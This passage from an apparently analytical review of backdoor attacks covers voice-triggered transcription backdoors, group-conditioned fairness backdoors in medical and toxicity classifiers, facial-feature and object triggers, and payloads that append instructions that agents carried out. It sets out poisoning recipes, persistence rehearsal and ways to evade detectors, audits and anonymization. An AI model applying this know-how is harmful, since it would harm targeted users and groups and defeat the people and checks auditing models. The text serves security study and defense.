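The larger Qwen2.5 model did well on Dench's voice but reached only 20.5% on the other voices. The researchers chose Dench because VoxCeleb2 has many recordings of her, and it is unclear whether those recordings or something about her voice made the attack easier. For most voices, the attack appears to threaten the larger transcription models more than audio language models.

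The backdoor still worked in most poor recording conditions. On Whisper-medium, the success rate for Dench's voice was 81.4% with background noise and 83.5% with an echo. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies reduced it to 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 49 points, so the backdoor must have failed almost completely in one of the three runs. Whether it worked at those frequencies depended largely on chance differences in training.

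### People who sound like the target

Randomly chosen speakers are an easy test of selectivity. Krčo and colleagues also tested the 16 voices most similar to each target's, 16 speakers of the same sex, and 16 with the same accent, using 20 clips per person.

False triggers varied widely by target voice. The backdoor triggered by Michael Sheen's voice had almost none on any size of Whisper. With Naomi Watts as the target, Whisper-medium produced the payload on 10.9% of clips from the most similar voices, affecting 10 of the 16 people. For Dench, the rate was 2.8% on Whisper-medium and 7.2% on Whisper-large, where the backdoor's success rate was also higher, at 99.5%.

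On Whisper-large, all 22 false triggers among people with Dench's accent came from two speakers. The payload appeared on more than half of their clips, about as often as it did for some of the intended targets on Whisper-medium.

A standard measure of voice similarity only partly predicted which other people would activate the backdoor, so an attacker cannot easily identify them in advance.

### What an auditor would notice

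An auditor without recordings of the target could still find signs of the attack in ordinary benchmarks. They are easy to spot with the Qwen models, because "I am hacked" appears in about a quarter or a fifth of the FLEURS transcripts. Each false trigger replaces the whole transcript and makes nearly every word wrong, so false triggers account for almost all of the rise in these models' error rates.

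Krčo and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor selectivity. Audio language models also respond to a written prompt, which may weaken the connection between the voice and the payload, and the second phase may overwrite some of what the model learned earlier.

Whisper-medium never produced the payload on FLEURS, but its error rate there doubled. An auditor who compared it with the original model would notice the increase, but might attribute it to careless fine-tuning rather than a backdoor. Parakeet would attract less attention, because its error rate rose by at most 1.6 points on any of the three benchmarks.

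Some benchmarks can even make a compromised model look better than the original. On LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings that the attack also uses for training, the larger Qwen2.5 model's error rate fell from 5.8% to 1.9%. On VoxPopuli, which contains speeches from the European Parliament, it fell from 12.9% to 10.4%. An auditor who ran only these two tests would see an improvement and almost no false triggers.

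### Three payloads

A fixed phrase is easy to measure, but the victim would notice it quickly. The second payload adds or removes a negation in what the target says, so that "I didn't agree" becomes "I did agree". Whisper-medium made the intended change in 35.0% of the target's clips where one was possible, compared with 1.6% for other speakers. The original model scored 3.4% on Dench's clips by the same measure, because of ordinary differences between transcripts.

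This payload is harder to learn because the right change depends on the sentence. The first training phase also matters more here, since only 12.6% of attacks succeeded without it. Its effect on selectivity is uncertain because Krčo and colleagues write that the false-trigger rate stayed at 1.6% without the first phase, but their table gives 4.0%.

A missing "not" is hard for a user to notice, but the damage to the rest of the model is easier to find because the error rate on FLEURS rose from 6.7% to 19.7%.

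The third payload leaves the transcript intact and adds an instruction at the end. Whisper-medium did this on 93.2% of Dench's clips. Language-model agents that received such transcripts as user requests often carried out the added instruction.

### Fine-tuning and anonymizing the voice

The researchers tested whether further training on clean speech would remove the backdoor. They tried VoxPopuli, VoxCeleb recordings without the target, and VoxCeleb recordings that included the target with correct transcripts. These are the backdoor's success rates, in percent:

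| Model | Target | Before | VoxPopuli | VoxCeleb without target | VoxCeleb with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | Dev Patel | 55.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Whisper-medium | Naomi Watts | 66.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Dev Patel | 41.8 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Naomi Watts | 50.9 | 45.7 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

Fine-tuning on any of the clean datasets was enough to remove the backdoors from Whisper-medium. On Qwen, only the dataset that included the target's speech removed both backdoors completely, and a developer who doesn't know the target cannot deliberately collect that person's speech. Krčo and colleagues call clean fine-tuning the clearest mitigation, but their results support this much better for Whisper than for Qwen.

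A service can also anonymize each recording before the model processes it. One method shifts the frequencies that make a voice recognizable but keeps the speaker's rhythm and intonation. Another generates a new recording of the same words in a different voice. Both reduced the attack's success rate to 12.9% or less.

The protection largely disappeared when the attacker anticipated it. Adding anonymized recordings of the target to the poisoned data raised success rates on anonymized speech to between 52.6% and 99.1%.

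Surprisingly, the attack worked even when the second method had replaced the voice. Some of the target's way of speaking may survive the process, or the backdoor may respond to the artificial voice itself, in which case it could also affect other users whose speech the service anonymizes. The success rates cover only the target's speech, so they do not distinguish between these explanations.

### From one voice to a group

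Other people of the same sex or accent mostly don't trigger a backdoor tied to Dench's voice. The backdoor is therefore selective for a person, but this doesn't show that a shared attribute could be the trigger. For an attribute to work as one, the model's vectors would have to encode it, and training would have to link the payload to it rather than to the individual voices in the poisoned data.

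Sex easily meets the first condition. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the vectors from three speech encoders and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best scores for sex were 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The best scores were 0.54 to 0.70 for accent and 0.35 to 0.40 for five age bands, compared with about 0.2 for guessing.

A speaker's sex may be easier to use as a trigger than their identity in some audio language models. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) found that information about who was speaking faded in the later layers, but a classifier for sex still scored 0.998 at the last layer. If other audio language models also lose information about identity, that could help explain why Krčo and colleagues had less success with most voices on these models.

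A model's answers about a speaker are a poor guide to which traits a backdoor could use. In *Beyond Transcription* (2025), a classifier identified speakers' gender from Whisper's encoder with 94.6% accuracy, while Qwen2-Audio, which uses the same encoder, was right 87.8% of the time when asked. The gap may be larger for accent. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), Qwen3-Omni named the speaker's gender correctly 98.3% of the time but the accent only 25.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. A model that cannot name an accent may still contain enough information about it for training to make that accent a trigger.

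Age is a less promising trigger, although training models to estimate it helps. Speech models that Fortier and colleagues trained for this task were off by an average of 5.2 to 6.9 years on VoxCeleb2, which might be accurate enough to tell broad age groups apart. But *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that several audio language models had particular trouble classifying elderly speakers, so a backdoor aimed at old people might miss many of them.

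A model may also infer age from what someone says. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026), two commercial voice systems almost always gave a child's age because they relied on the script instead of the speaker's voice. A backdoor trained on recordings of children could similarly learn to respond to childish topics and so affect adults who talk about them.

The experiment closest to targeting a user group used accent as the trigger, and its results were weak. Lin and colleagues trained the three audio language models to comply with harmful requests spoken in a certain accent. On the researchers' own test set, the attack's success rates were 34.3%, 40.7% and 78.2%, compared with 100% on every model when the trigger was speaking speed or emotion. The next table adds three other sets of harmful requests and averages the results across the models. Its last column shows the share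 of requests without the accent that the models failed to refuse.

| Test set | Complied with the accent (%) | Complied without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSafe (used in training) | 51.1 | 1.1 |
| AdvBench | 53.0 | 45.3 |
| JailbreakBench | 52.0 | 45.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 8.0 | 19.3 |

The accent hardly raised compliance outside the set used in training, and on MaliciousInstruct the models complied less often with the accent than without it. Lin and colleagues produced the accent by altering recordings, so people who naturally speak that way might not activate the backdoor.

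In *SPBA*, Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) planted "male" and "female" triggers, along with emotional ones, in the same speech classifiers and reached success rates above 99%. Each trigger was a synthetic voice modeled on particular recordings. The models must have learned something narrower than the speaker's sex, because accuracy on ordinary speech changed by less than one percentage point. If they had responded to sex in general, nearly every ordinary recording would have activated one of the triggers.

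A trigger based on sex would also be hard to hide, even though models represent sex clearly. It would affect about half the speakers in a typical benchmark, and a payload like "I am hacked" would be noticed immediately. A less common accent could be missing from the benchmark, but the backdoor would have to distinguish it from similar accents with few errors.

As with dialects, a subtle payload could be hard to distinguish from bias the model already had. *VoiceBBQ* (2025) tested two speech models with no planted backdoor. LLaMA-Omni's answers differed significantly with the speaker's gender and accent, while Qwen2-Audio's hardly changed.

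## Triggers that harm one demographic group and spare another

A group-conditioned trigger works only when someone adds it to the input, unlike a trigger based on language or voice. Researchers first built such triggers for image classifiers, then for text classifiers, and in 2026 for models that take both images and text.

### From skin photographs to toxic comments

*TrojFair* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical attacker who tampers with some of the photographs used to train a classifier for skin conditions. The classifier treats light and dark skin alike until a small pattern appears in the picture. It then labels dark-skinned patients' harmless conditions as malignant.

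The obvious way to plant such a backdoor is to add the trigger only to pictures from the target group and change their labels. The researchers tried this on a classifier that sorts faces by age, with women as the target group and "0 to 9 years" as the false label. The trigger worked on 99.6% of women but also on 98.9% of men. No training example showed the trigger on a man's face, so training never penalized the model for responding to it on men.

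The researchers therefore also added the trigger to some men's pictures and left those labels correct. These pictures work like the negative samples in a two-key attack, with the group as the second key. Adding them made the backdoor more selective but weakened it for women, so the researchers adjusted the trigger's appearance to restore some of its effect on women.

Xue and colleagues used the same steps for BadFair, their attack on toxic-comment filters. The table lists success rates in percent, and each row after the second adds to the one before.

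| Poisoning method | TrojFair: women | TrojFair: men | BadFair: comments on Jewish topics | BadFair: other comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and changed labels for every group | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| Trigger and changed labels for the target group only | 99.6 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 97.4 |
| Plus trigger and correct labels for the other group | 90.4 | 35.3 | 79.5 | 24.4 |
| Plus an optimized trigger | 97.1 | 22.1 | 91.1 | 21.8 |

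Even the final versions affect more than a fifth of the inputs they should spare. If half of all triggered inputs concern the target group, about 81% of the inputs the attack affects will too. With 1% of the data poisoned, TrojFair still succeeded on 87.6% of women, but its success rate on men, the group it was meant to spare, rose to 40.9%. Sparing the other group therefore takes more poisoned data than making the trigger work on the target group.

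TrojFair was more selective on skin images. Across two datasets and two model types, it succeeded on 89% to 94% of the target group and 4% to 14% of other patients.

Some of BadFair's groups are loosely defined. For news stories, Xue and colleagues defined the group "Asia" by a list of keywords that includes "China" and "Mekong" but also "Red Square" and "G20 Summit". This test showed the sharpest separation between groups, with the attack succeeding on about 95% of stories in the group and 9% to 14% of other stories. A model can learn a list of words more easily than a demographic trait, so this result probably overstates how well the method would work on people.

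The trigger keeps the bias out of ordinary tests. An older attack changed the target group's labels without using a trigger. In the comparison by Xue and colleagues, it reduced accuracy on ordinary comments from 89.3% to 71.2% and opened a gap of 75.8 points between the groups. BadFair, which uses a trigger, left accuracy at 88.4% and the gap at 3.15 points, compared with 2.67 points for an unpoisoned model.

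BadFair evaded two standard detectors. One flagged only 6 of 50 BadFair models and the other only 9, though each flagged at least 45 of 50 models with conventional backdoors. These detectors try to reconstruct a trigger from sample inputs, which is harder when the trigger works on only one group.

### Measuring the gap between groups

All of these papers measure unfairness by the difference in accuracy between the groups:

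$$
\text{gap}=\big|\,\text{accuracy for the target group}-\text{accuracy for everyone else}\,\big|
$$

They calculate it separately for clean and triggered inputs. An attacker wants it to be small for clean inputs and large for triggered ones.

Luo and Shu used this measure for their Persistent Fairness Backdoor Attack (PFBA), which targets multimodal models. In their main experiment, LLaVA-1.5 diagnosed skin lesions from close-up images in the HAM10000 dataset. The attack targeted women, and its payload was a diagnosis of melanoma. On triggered images, the model was right for 60.47% of men and 11.31% of women, a gap of 49.16 percentage points. Many of the women it diagnosed correctly probably had melanoma, since the payload was the correct answer for them.

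The gap does not show how much of the difference the trigger caused. For that, one also needs the accuracy on clean images:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images (%) | 83.93 | 75.58 | 8.35, women ahead |
| Accuracy on triggered images (%) | 11.31 | 60.47 | 49.16, men ahead |
| Points lost to the trigger | 72.62 | 15.11 | |

The trigger lowered women's scores by 57.5 points more than men's. This difference is larger than the gap between their final scores because women scored higher before the attack. Men's scores also fell by 15 points, so the trigger did not fully spare them.

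A small gap between groups can be equally misleading. The conventional backdoor in the TrojFair experiments ruined nearly every triggered answer for both sexes, with a gap of only 0.95 points between them. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) found related problems in models without planted backdoors. The gap was sometimes small because the model treated every group badly. When harmful answers were rare overall, one group could receive them several times as often as another and the gap would still be small.

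### How PFBA separates the groups

Luo and Shu imagine an attacker who trains and publishes a medical model. A hospital downloads the model and keeps fine-tuning it as new kinds of data arrive, a practice known as continual learning. The attacker has no access to the hospital's data or methods.

The basic training objective has three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}(\theta)={}&\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\big[-\log p_\theta(a\mid v,q)\big]\\
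&+\mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}\big[-\log p_\theta(a\mid \tau(v,q))\big]\\
&+\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[-\log p_\theta(a^{*}\mid \tau(v,q))\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

This splits the triggered term of the standard objective into two terms, one with the attacker's answer *a*\* for the target group and one with the correct answer *a* for everyone else.

A close-up of a mole shows little obvious evidence of the patient's sex, so the model has to tell the groups apart using subtle cues in the image or any information in the question. This may be partly why the trigger also affected some men.

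TrojFair and BadFair stop at objectives of this kind, which constrain only the model's answers. According to Luo and Shu, a model can meet such an objective with features close to its output, and later training easily overwrites those. PFBA therefore adds three terms that act on the vectors inside the model. Let *h* be the vector for a clean input at a chosen layer, *h*<sub>τ</sub> the vector for the same input with the trigger, and μ the average *h*<sub>τ</sub> for the target group in the current batch of training examples. The terms are averages of these quantities:

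| Term | Applies to | Quantity that training reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Everyone else | 1 − cos(*h*, *h*<sub>τ</sub>) |
| Repelling | Target group | max(0, cos(*h*, *h*<sub>τ</sub>)) |
| Clustering | Target group | 1 − cos(*h*<sub>τ</sub>, μ) |

Here cos is cosine similarity. Anchoring keeps a man's vector pointing the same way with or without the trigger, so the rest of the model will probably give the same answer. Repelling makes a woman's triggered vector dissimilar to her clean one. Clustering then gathers the women's triggered vectors in one small region.

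The clustering term is meant mainly to help the backdoor survive later training. Such training could move scattered triggered vectors in different directions, returning some to the region that produces correct answers, whereas a compact cluster tends to move together. Luo and Shu took this idea from earlier work on image encoders, which found that defenses remove a backdoor more easily when its vectors are dispersed.

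### Practicing for later updates

A trigger that works on the published model may stop working once the hospital has changed it. The attacker therefore rehearses such changes before publishing:

1. The attacker plants a first version of the backdoor.
2. The attacker fine-tunes the model on clean data of the kind that a hospital might use, such as images from other parts of the body.
3. The attacker adjusts the trigger until it works on the changed model, then repeats the second and third steps with more data.
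4. The attacker plants the backdoor again with the final trigger and publishes the model.

Fine-tuning overwrites some of a model's features but mostly preserves those needed for almost any task. A trigger that depends on the overwritten features fails during the rehearsed fine-tuning, and the adjustments push it toward the preserved ones. The robot-control attack in *Inject Once Survive Later* used a related idea to select which parts of the model to poison, rather than to change the trigger.

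Luo and Shu tested the two additions separately. After two updates, the gap on triggered skin images was 30.90 points with the full method, 24.24 without the three vector terms, and 18.41 without the rehearsal, so the rehearsal contributed more to persistence. Removing the vector terms also widened the gap on clean images from 0.62 to 3.28 points.

### What remained after two updates

The main experiments compare PFBA with versions of TrojFair and BadFair that Luo and Shu adapted to multimodal models. The second dataset, CheXpert, contains chest X-rays. Its target group is men, and the payload is a diagnosis of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The researchers updated each model in three ways: with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and with O-LoRA and SEFE, which aim to reduce forgetting. The table gives the gap on triggered images in points, with the range across the three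 methods.

| Dataset | Attack | Before updates | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | PFBA | 49.2 | 28.0–32.6 | 27.6–33.0 |
| HAM10000 | TrojFair | 64.3 | 14.1–21.0 | 8.8–10.1 |
| HAM10000 | BadFair | 55.7 | 7.8–12.8 | 5.9–7.3 |
| CheXpert | PFBA | 22.7 | 16.5–17.2 | 13.7–15.3 |
| CheXpert | TrojFair | 34.1 | 4.2–10.8 | 1.0–7.7 |
| CheXpert | BadFair | 32.1 | 4.7–6.7 | 1.6–3.6 |

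PFBA started with the smallest gap on both datasets and ended with the largest.

The accuracy gap between women and men makes PFBA look more durable than it was. On HAM10000, two LoRA updates raised women's accuracy on triggered images from 11% to 62%, so the backdoor lost much of its strength. The gap stayed large because men's accuracy also rose, from 60% to 93%. The reported percentages match a final test set of 77 images from women and 133 from men. If those were the counts, the trigger increased wrong answers after the updates from 3 to 29 for women and from 6 to 9 for men. The backdoor had also become more selective. The three update methods differ by about three images for each sex, which is too few to rank them.

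On CheXpert, the gap hides a different change. This table shows accuracy in percent after two LoRA updates, without and then with the trigger.

| Attack | Men (target group) | Women | Gap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFBA | 59.1 → 48.1 | 53.9 → 62.6 | 14.4 |
| TrojFair | 57.4 → 29.1 | 55.9 → 34.8 | 5.7 |
| BadFair | 56.9 → 30.5 | 55.2 → 33.1 | 2.6 |

Luo and Shu say the older attacks showed small gaps because the updates had erased their backdoors. That is roughly true on HAM10000, but on CheXpert the triggers still lowered accuracy by more than 20 points for both sexes. These backdoors apparently kept much of their effect but no longer depended on the patient's group. Both older attacks harmed men more than PFBA did, whose trigger lowered men's accuracy by 11 points and raised women's by almost 9.

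Another possibility is that the older triggers make an X-ray harder to read. Running them on a model without a backdoor would show whether this is true, but the study has no such comparison. The comparison is also missing for PFBA, whose image trigger is a type of adversarial perturbation and so might mislead a clean model to some extent.

It is also unclear whether the updates used only clean data. Under the threat model, the attacker has no access to the hospital's data, but according to the description of the setup, 10% "of the training data at each stage" was poisoned. If that includes the two updates, they partly taught the model the backdoor again. This would not explain why PFBA outlasted the other attacks, as long as all three were treated the same way.

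The results varied widely on other models. With Qwen2.5-VL, the gap between men and women on skin images was 15 to 17 points after two updates, but the model was right on only about 10% of all triggered images, so the trigger must have caused errors on most images of men too. With DeepSeek-VL, the gap grew from 12 points to about 70 during the updates. Its overall accuracy on triggered images also rose, which suggests that accuracy recovered for men but not for women.

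A hospital's patients may also differ from the people in the attacker's data. When Luo and Shu planted the backdoor with HAM10000 and tested it on HIBA, a set of skin images from Argentina, the gap between groups for LLaVA never exceeded 7 points. The trigger still produced the payload for 48% to 63% of women, so the backdoor again seems to have lost more of its selectivity than its effectiveness. The rehearsal works best when the attacker can predict what the later data will look like.

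### Why replaying old data can help the attacker

Developers often mix some old examples into each update so that the model does not forget earlier tasks. Luo and Shu found that this method, called experience replay, produced the widest gap on HAM10000, although it might be expected to weaken a backdoor by reinforcing correct behavior. With replay, the gap reached 71.3 points after two updates, compared with 58 to 69 points for the other three methods, and the trigger produced the payload for more than 98% of women.

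They attribute this to replay protecting whatever the model learned at the start, including the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar effect in text models, where methods that reduce forgetting also made a backdoor more persistent.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The 58 to 69 points for the other methods are about twice the 28 to 33 points in the main results for the same model and dataset, so the figures must come from different runs or settings. Within the replay experiment, the increase was only 2 to 13 points. It also matters which examples the developer replays, because old data that contains poisoned examples would teach the backdoor directly, while a hospital's own clean data would not.

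Other work supports the broader point that a backdoor can survive training meant to improve a model. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors that made models write vulnerable code stayed active through reinforcement learning for safety. The 2026 paper also concludes that how an attacker trains a backdoor can affect whether it survives later training.

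### Two defenses

Luo and Shu tested two standard defenses at every stage. Spectral signatures removes training examples with unusual vectors. Fine-pruning removes some of the model's units and then fine-tunes the rest.

| After two updates | Payload for women (%) | Gap on triggered images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.8 | 14.6 |
| Spectral signatures | 89.6 | 16.1 |
| Fine-pruning, 30% of units | 76.6 | 5.7 |

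Neither defense removed the backdoor. Fine-pruning cut the gap between women and men by more than half, but the trigger still worked on about three-quarters of women. The gap without a defense again differed from the main results, this time by being about half as large. With 94.8% of women affected and a gap of only 14.6 points, the trigger probably misled the model about most men too. The experiment is therefore better evidence about removing backdoors in general than about removing one that spares a group.

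Luo and Shu argue that the remaining 5.7 points would still exceed the level at which fairness audits typically flag a model, although they cite no threshold. An ordinary audit would measure only the gap on clean images, which was larger than 5.7 points before any updates.

### How well hidden is the backdoor?

The case for stealth rests mostly on clean HAM10000 images after two updates, when PFBA's gap was between 0.6 and 1.5 points. A hospital would more likely audit the model when it first downloads it. These are the gaps at that point:

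| Attack | Women's accuracy (%) | Men's accuracy (%) | Gap on clean images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFBA | 83.93 | 75.58 | 8.35 |
| TrojFair | 82.14 | 72.87 | 9.27 |
| BadFair | 81.50 | 73.20 | 8.30 |

A careful auditor would notice the 8-point gap but might wrongly conclude that men need protection, because the model does better for women, the group the attacker wants to harm.

Luo and Shu do not report results for an unpoisoned model, so we cannot tell how much of this gap the poisoning caused. All three attacks produced a similar gap, which could mean that the dataset is harder for men, but all three also poisoned women's images, so the poisoning could still have contributed. Chance may have contributed too. The PFBA percentages fit a test set of 168 images from women and 258 from men, which would give a 95% interval for the gap of about 1 to 16 points.

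The earlier papers included unpoisoned models. On one skin dataset, Zheng and colleagues found a gap of 13.13 points between age groups before poisoning and 13.73 after. The attack was well hidden there because the model was already unfair and poisoning hardly widened the gap. On another dataset, one model's gap rose from 4.75 to 6.74 points.

Whether an auditor notices the attack also depends on the measure. BadFair raised the accuracy gap between groups by only about half a point, but it raised the gap in how often the filter gave each group a particular label from 14.3 to 18.5 points. An auditor with a clean model for comparison could notice the larger change.

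PFBA was also less stealthy outside HAM10000. On CheXpert, the gap on clean images was 5.4 points at the start and between 2.7 and 11.3 points after one update. With DeepSeek-VL on skin images, the gap was 13.8 points at the start and still about 10 after two updates.

### Who would add the trigger in a hospital?

The attacker in this scenario publishes a model and then loses control of it, but the backdoor does nothing until someone adds the trigger. In PFBA, the trigger is a faint change across the whole image combined with text added to the question. Neither a patient nor a doctor using the system normally can add it by accident.

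The most plausible attacker is someone who controls the software between the camera and the model. That person could change every image and add the extra text to a standard question template. But someone with that much access has simpler options, such as altering the diagnoses directly. If the software can read the patient's sex from the medical record, it could also add an ordinary trigger only to women's images.

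PFBA still offers such an attacker some advantages. The software can treat every image the same way, so its code contains no rule about women for a reviewer to find. It also doesn't need the patient's sex as an input, because the model itself distinguishes between the sexes.

A trigger that someone could place in front of the camera would need less access, but the available results show a weak effect. When Luo and Shu tried a square patch and a colored border, the gap after two updates was 9.5 points with the patch and 11.2 with the border, compared with 30.9 for the change to the whole image. The patch is the closest to a sticker beside a mole, and it did little better than TrojFair. A faint change to the whole image may be fragile, however. In the attack on connectors, JPEG compression stopped the altered pictures from working until the attackers accounted for it.

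The toxic-comment filter is a more realistic setting for a group-conditioned trigger, because whoever writes an abusive comment can add the trigger phrase and benefits when the filter lets the comment through.

### Natural facial features as triggers

An attacker needs no access to a hospital's software to use a trigger that looks like an ordinary facial feature, and some people may have that feature without knowing it is a trigger. *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in a face-image encoder. In its scenario, the attacker publishes the encoder, and a developer builds a classifier for race, emotion or age on it. The triggers were thick eyebrows, red lips, glasses and a beard, which software drew to fit each face.

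Training pulls the vectors of triggered faces toward those of a target class and keeps other vectors close to the originals. A further loss term makes the triggered vectors change sharply when noise is added to the image, which evades several defenses that flag inputs whose results stay suspiciously stable under noise. One such defense cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 1.2% when this term was left out, but had no effect when it was included.

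For a race classifier with "White" as the target class, the success rate was 99.8% for eyebrows, 98.7% for lips, 96.1% for glasses and 81.9% for beards.

The eyebrow trigger is meant to have the same effect on everyone, so this is not a group-conditioned backdoor. Chen and colleagues checked this using the five race labels in their test set. Success rates for the four groups other than White ranged from 99.08% to 99.74%. Accuracy on clean pictures changed little, by between −0.9 and +2.2 points depending on the group. Accuracy for the heterogeneous group "Others" was only 27.1%, but it was already 27.9% with the clean encoder.

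These figures come from faces on which software drew the trigger, so they do not show how often someone's own eyebrows, lipstick or glasses activate the backdoor. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this, and that such features vary with age, culture, skin tone and gender expression. If real features do activate the backdoor, it will affect some groups more than others, perhaps without the attacker intending it; a lipstick trigger, for example, would mostly affect women.

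Accidental activation cannot have been very common on the clean test pictures, because overall accuracy in identifying race was 76.9% with the backdoored encoder and 76.3% with the clean one. But 50 accidental activations among the 4,741 pictures would lower accuracy by at most about one point, and other small changes could hide a drop of that size. If all 50 pictures showed people who share a style of makeup, the harm to that group could be serious.

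The encoder may have learned to ignore real thick eyebrows and glasses. Its training pictures presumably included people with these features, and the objective kept the vectors for those pictures unchanged. The pictures would have acted as unplanned negative samples, so the backdoor would respond to something particular about the drawn version. People with the real features would then be less likely to trigger it by accident, but the trigger would also be harder to reproduce with real makeup, which Chen and colleagues have not yet tried. In their simulations, strong blur and JPEG compression greatly reduced the success rate.

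A backdoored encoder can also change whom a search finds. In a face-search test by Chen and colleagues, when the trigger was present, the top result belonged to the attacker's chosen group 55.8% of the time with the backdoored encoder and 11.7% with a clean one. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a backdoor that shifts image-search results toward men or women. A stronger shift made the search less accurate, which could reveal the attack.

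A defense that rejected pictures with suspicious features would itself be unfair, because people who wear glasses or have beards would face more false alarms whether or not the encoder contained a backdoor. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend looking for abnormal behavior in the model rather than rejecting pictures for their features.

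## Objects, logos and road scenes as triggers

Photographs show what people own, where they have been and what they want to discuss. An attacker could use any of these details as a trigger to target a group, although the object or place is often only loosely associated with that group.

| Feature in the picture | People the attacker might want to select | Other people who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
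| A product, such as a car or laptop | Its owners | Shoppers, reviewers and passers-by who photograph it |
| A landmark or mural | Residents or visitors | Anyone who asks about a picture of it from the web |
| A watermark that an app adds | Users of the app | People who repost its pictures |
| A disease visible on an X-ray | Patients who have it | Doctors and students who study the same X-ray |

Suppose 20,000 of a service's 1,000,000 users own a certain product and each user sends one photograph. The product appears in 30% of the owners' photographs and 1% of everyone else's. Even a backdoor that recognized the product perfectly would affect 6,000 owners and 9,800 other people, so only 38% of the people affected would be owners.

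The studies discussed here all measured how models responded to pictures, not which users a backdoor affected, so any claim that an object or place selects a group of users is an inference.

### Talking about an object in one's own photograph

Yin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-Activated Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, point out that attackers can rarely add a patch to a user's photograph or an odd word to a user's question, because users choose both themselves. Their backdoor instead activates when the model's own reply mentions an attacker-chosen object in the photograph.

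In an example from Yin and colleagues, a photograph shows cows and several parked cars. A user who asks which animals are present gets a normal answer. When the user asks what else is there, the model calls the cars BMWs and adds an advertisement with a phishing link. The user supplies the trigger by submitting a photograph that contains the object and asking a question that leads the model to mention it. Yin and colleagues nevertheless say the attack has no trigger, because nobody adds anything to the input.

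The researchers planted the backdoor for each object with 400 pictures, 350 of which contained it. GPT-4 Vision wrote three questions and answers for each of those 350 pictures. At least one answer mentioned the object and at least one did not. The researchers added the advertisement only to answers that mentioned the object. The other answers were negative samples, which taught the model that the object's presence in the picture is not enough to trigger the advertisement.

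Ordinary fine-tuning on this data gave uneven results, which the researchers attribute to the abrupt change of subject where the advertisement begins. They added a loss term that strengthens the model's attention to the object and the brand name at that point. With cars as the trigger and the phishing link in the payload, this raised the success rate on LLaVA-7B from 81.8% to 96.9% and cut the false-trigger rate from 13.3% to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning with five times as many pictures gave a success rate of 94.4% and a false-trigger rate of 4.6%.

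The main tests used cars, laptops and sandwiches, with two advertisements for each. For each object, the researchers used 300 new photographs that contained it and asked two questions about each photograph, one about the object and one about something else. The ranges below cover all six combinations of object and advertisement.

| Model | Success when the reply mentions the object (%) | False triggers when it does not (%) |
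|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 95.9–100 | 0–3.7 |
| LLaVA-13B | 96.9–100 | 0–2.4 |
| MiniGPT4-7B | 94.7–98.3 | 0–1.9 |
| MiniGPT4-13B | 95.0–99.6 | 0–3.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 96.0–100 | 0–20.6 |

Up to 4.7% of replies to photographs without the object still contained the brand name or the advertisement. The model's score on a general test of visual questions hardly changed, from 32.9 before the attack to 33.3 after it.

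The scoring may miss some misfires because it depends on what the model mentions. In one test, InstructBLIP mentioned a laptop in 443 of 600 replies, although only about 300 of the questions concerned laptops. All 443 replies included the advertisement and counted as successes. If the backdoor made the model bring up laptops unprompted, this measure would not show it. Yin and colleagues do not give the corresponding count for a clean model, so some of those mentions may be normal.

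This backdoor selects people by the subject of their conversation. Someone who photographs a street and asks about the traffic would see the car advertisement whether or not they own a car, while a car owner who asks about a cow would not see it. A fraudster may find a person's interest in a product more useful than their ownership of it.

Yin and colleagues also tested a medical model on chest X-rays, with a disease as the trigger and an advertisement for a fake treatment as the payload. The attack had a success rate of at least 98% for both diseases tested, pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). On X-rays that did not show the disease, the advertisement appeared in 4.2% of replies for pneumonia and 6.0% for pneumothorax. If 2% of a clinic's X-rays showed a pneumothorax, only about a quarter of the X-rays that produced the advertisement would come from people who had one.

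The disease is an imprecise proxy for patients in other ways too. A doctor may be the only person who reads the reply. Under the scoring rule, any reply that names the disease should contain the advertisement, which could include a reply that rules the disease out. People who are worried about pneumonia but don't have it might then see the advertisement too.

Further training on clean conversations weakened the backdoor, but 200 conversations had almost no effect. A service could check replies for unfamiliar links, which would catch this payload even if no one knew the trigger. Filtering the input would not help, because the photograph and question are both genuine.

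### Logos and watermarks

In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a less conspicuous payload. They trained models to replace one word in a description when a small logo appeared in the picture, for example writing "cat" instead of "dog". The logo has no effect if the normal description contains no dog, because the training data also included pictures with the logo but no dog, paired with their normal descriptions. A second version of the attack adds the attacker's text to the normal answer, whatever else the picture shows.

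The table lists average success rates for LLaVA-1.5, in percent. Each average covers five choices of words or added text, with 100 test pictures per choice.

| Payload | Describing a picture | Answering a short question |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced | 97.4 | 65.2 |
| Text added | 99.6 | 28.2 |

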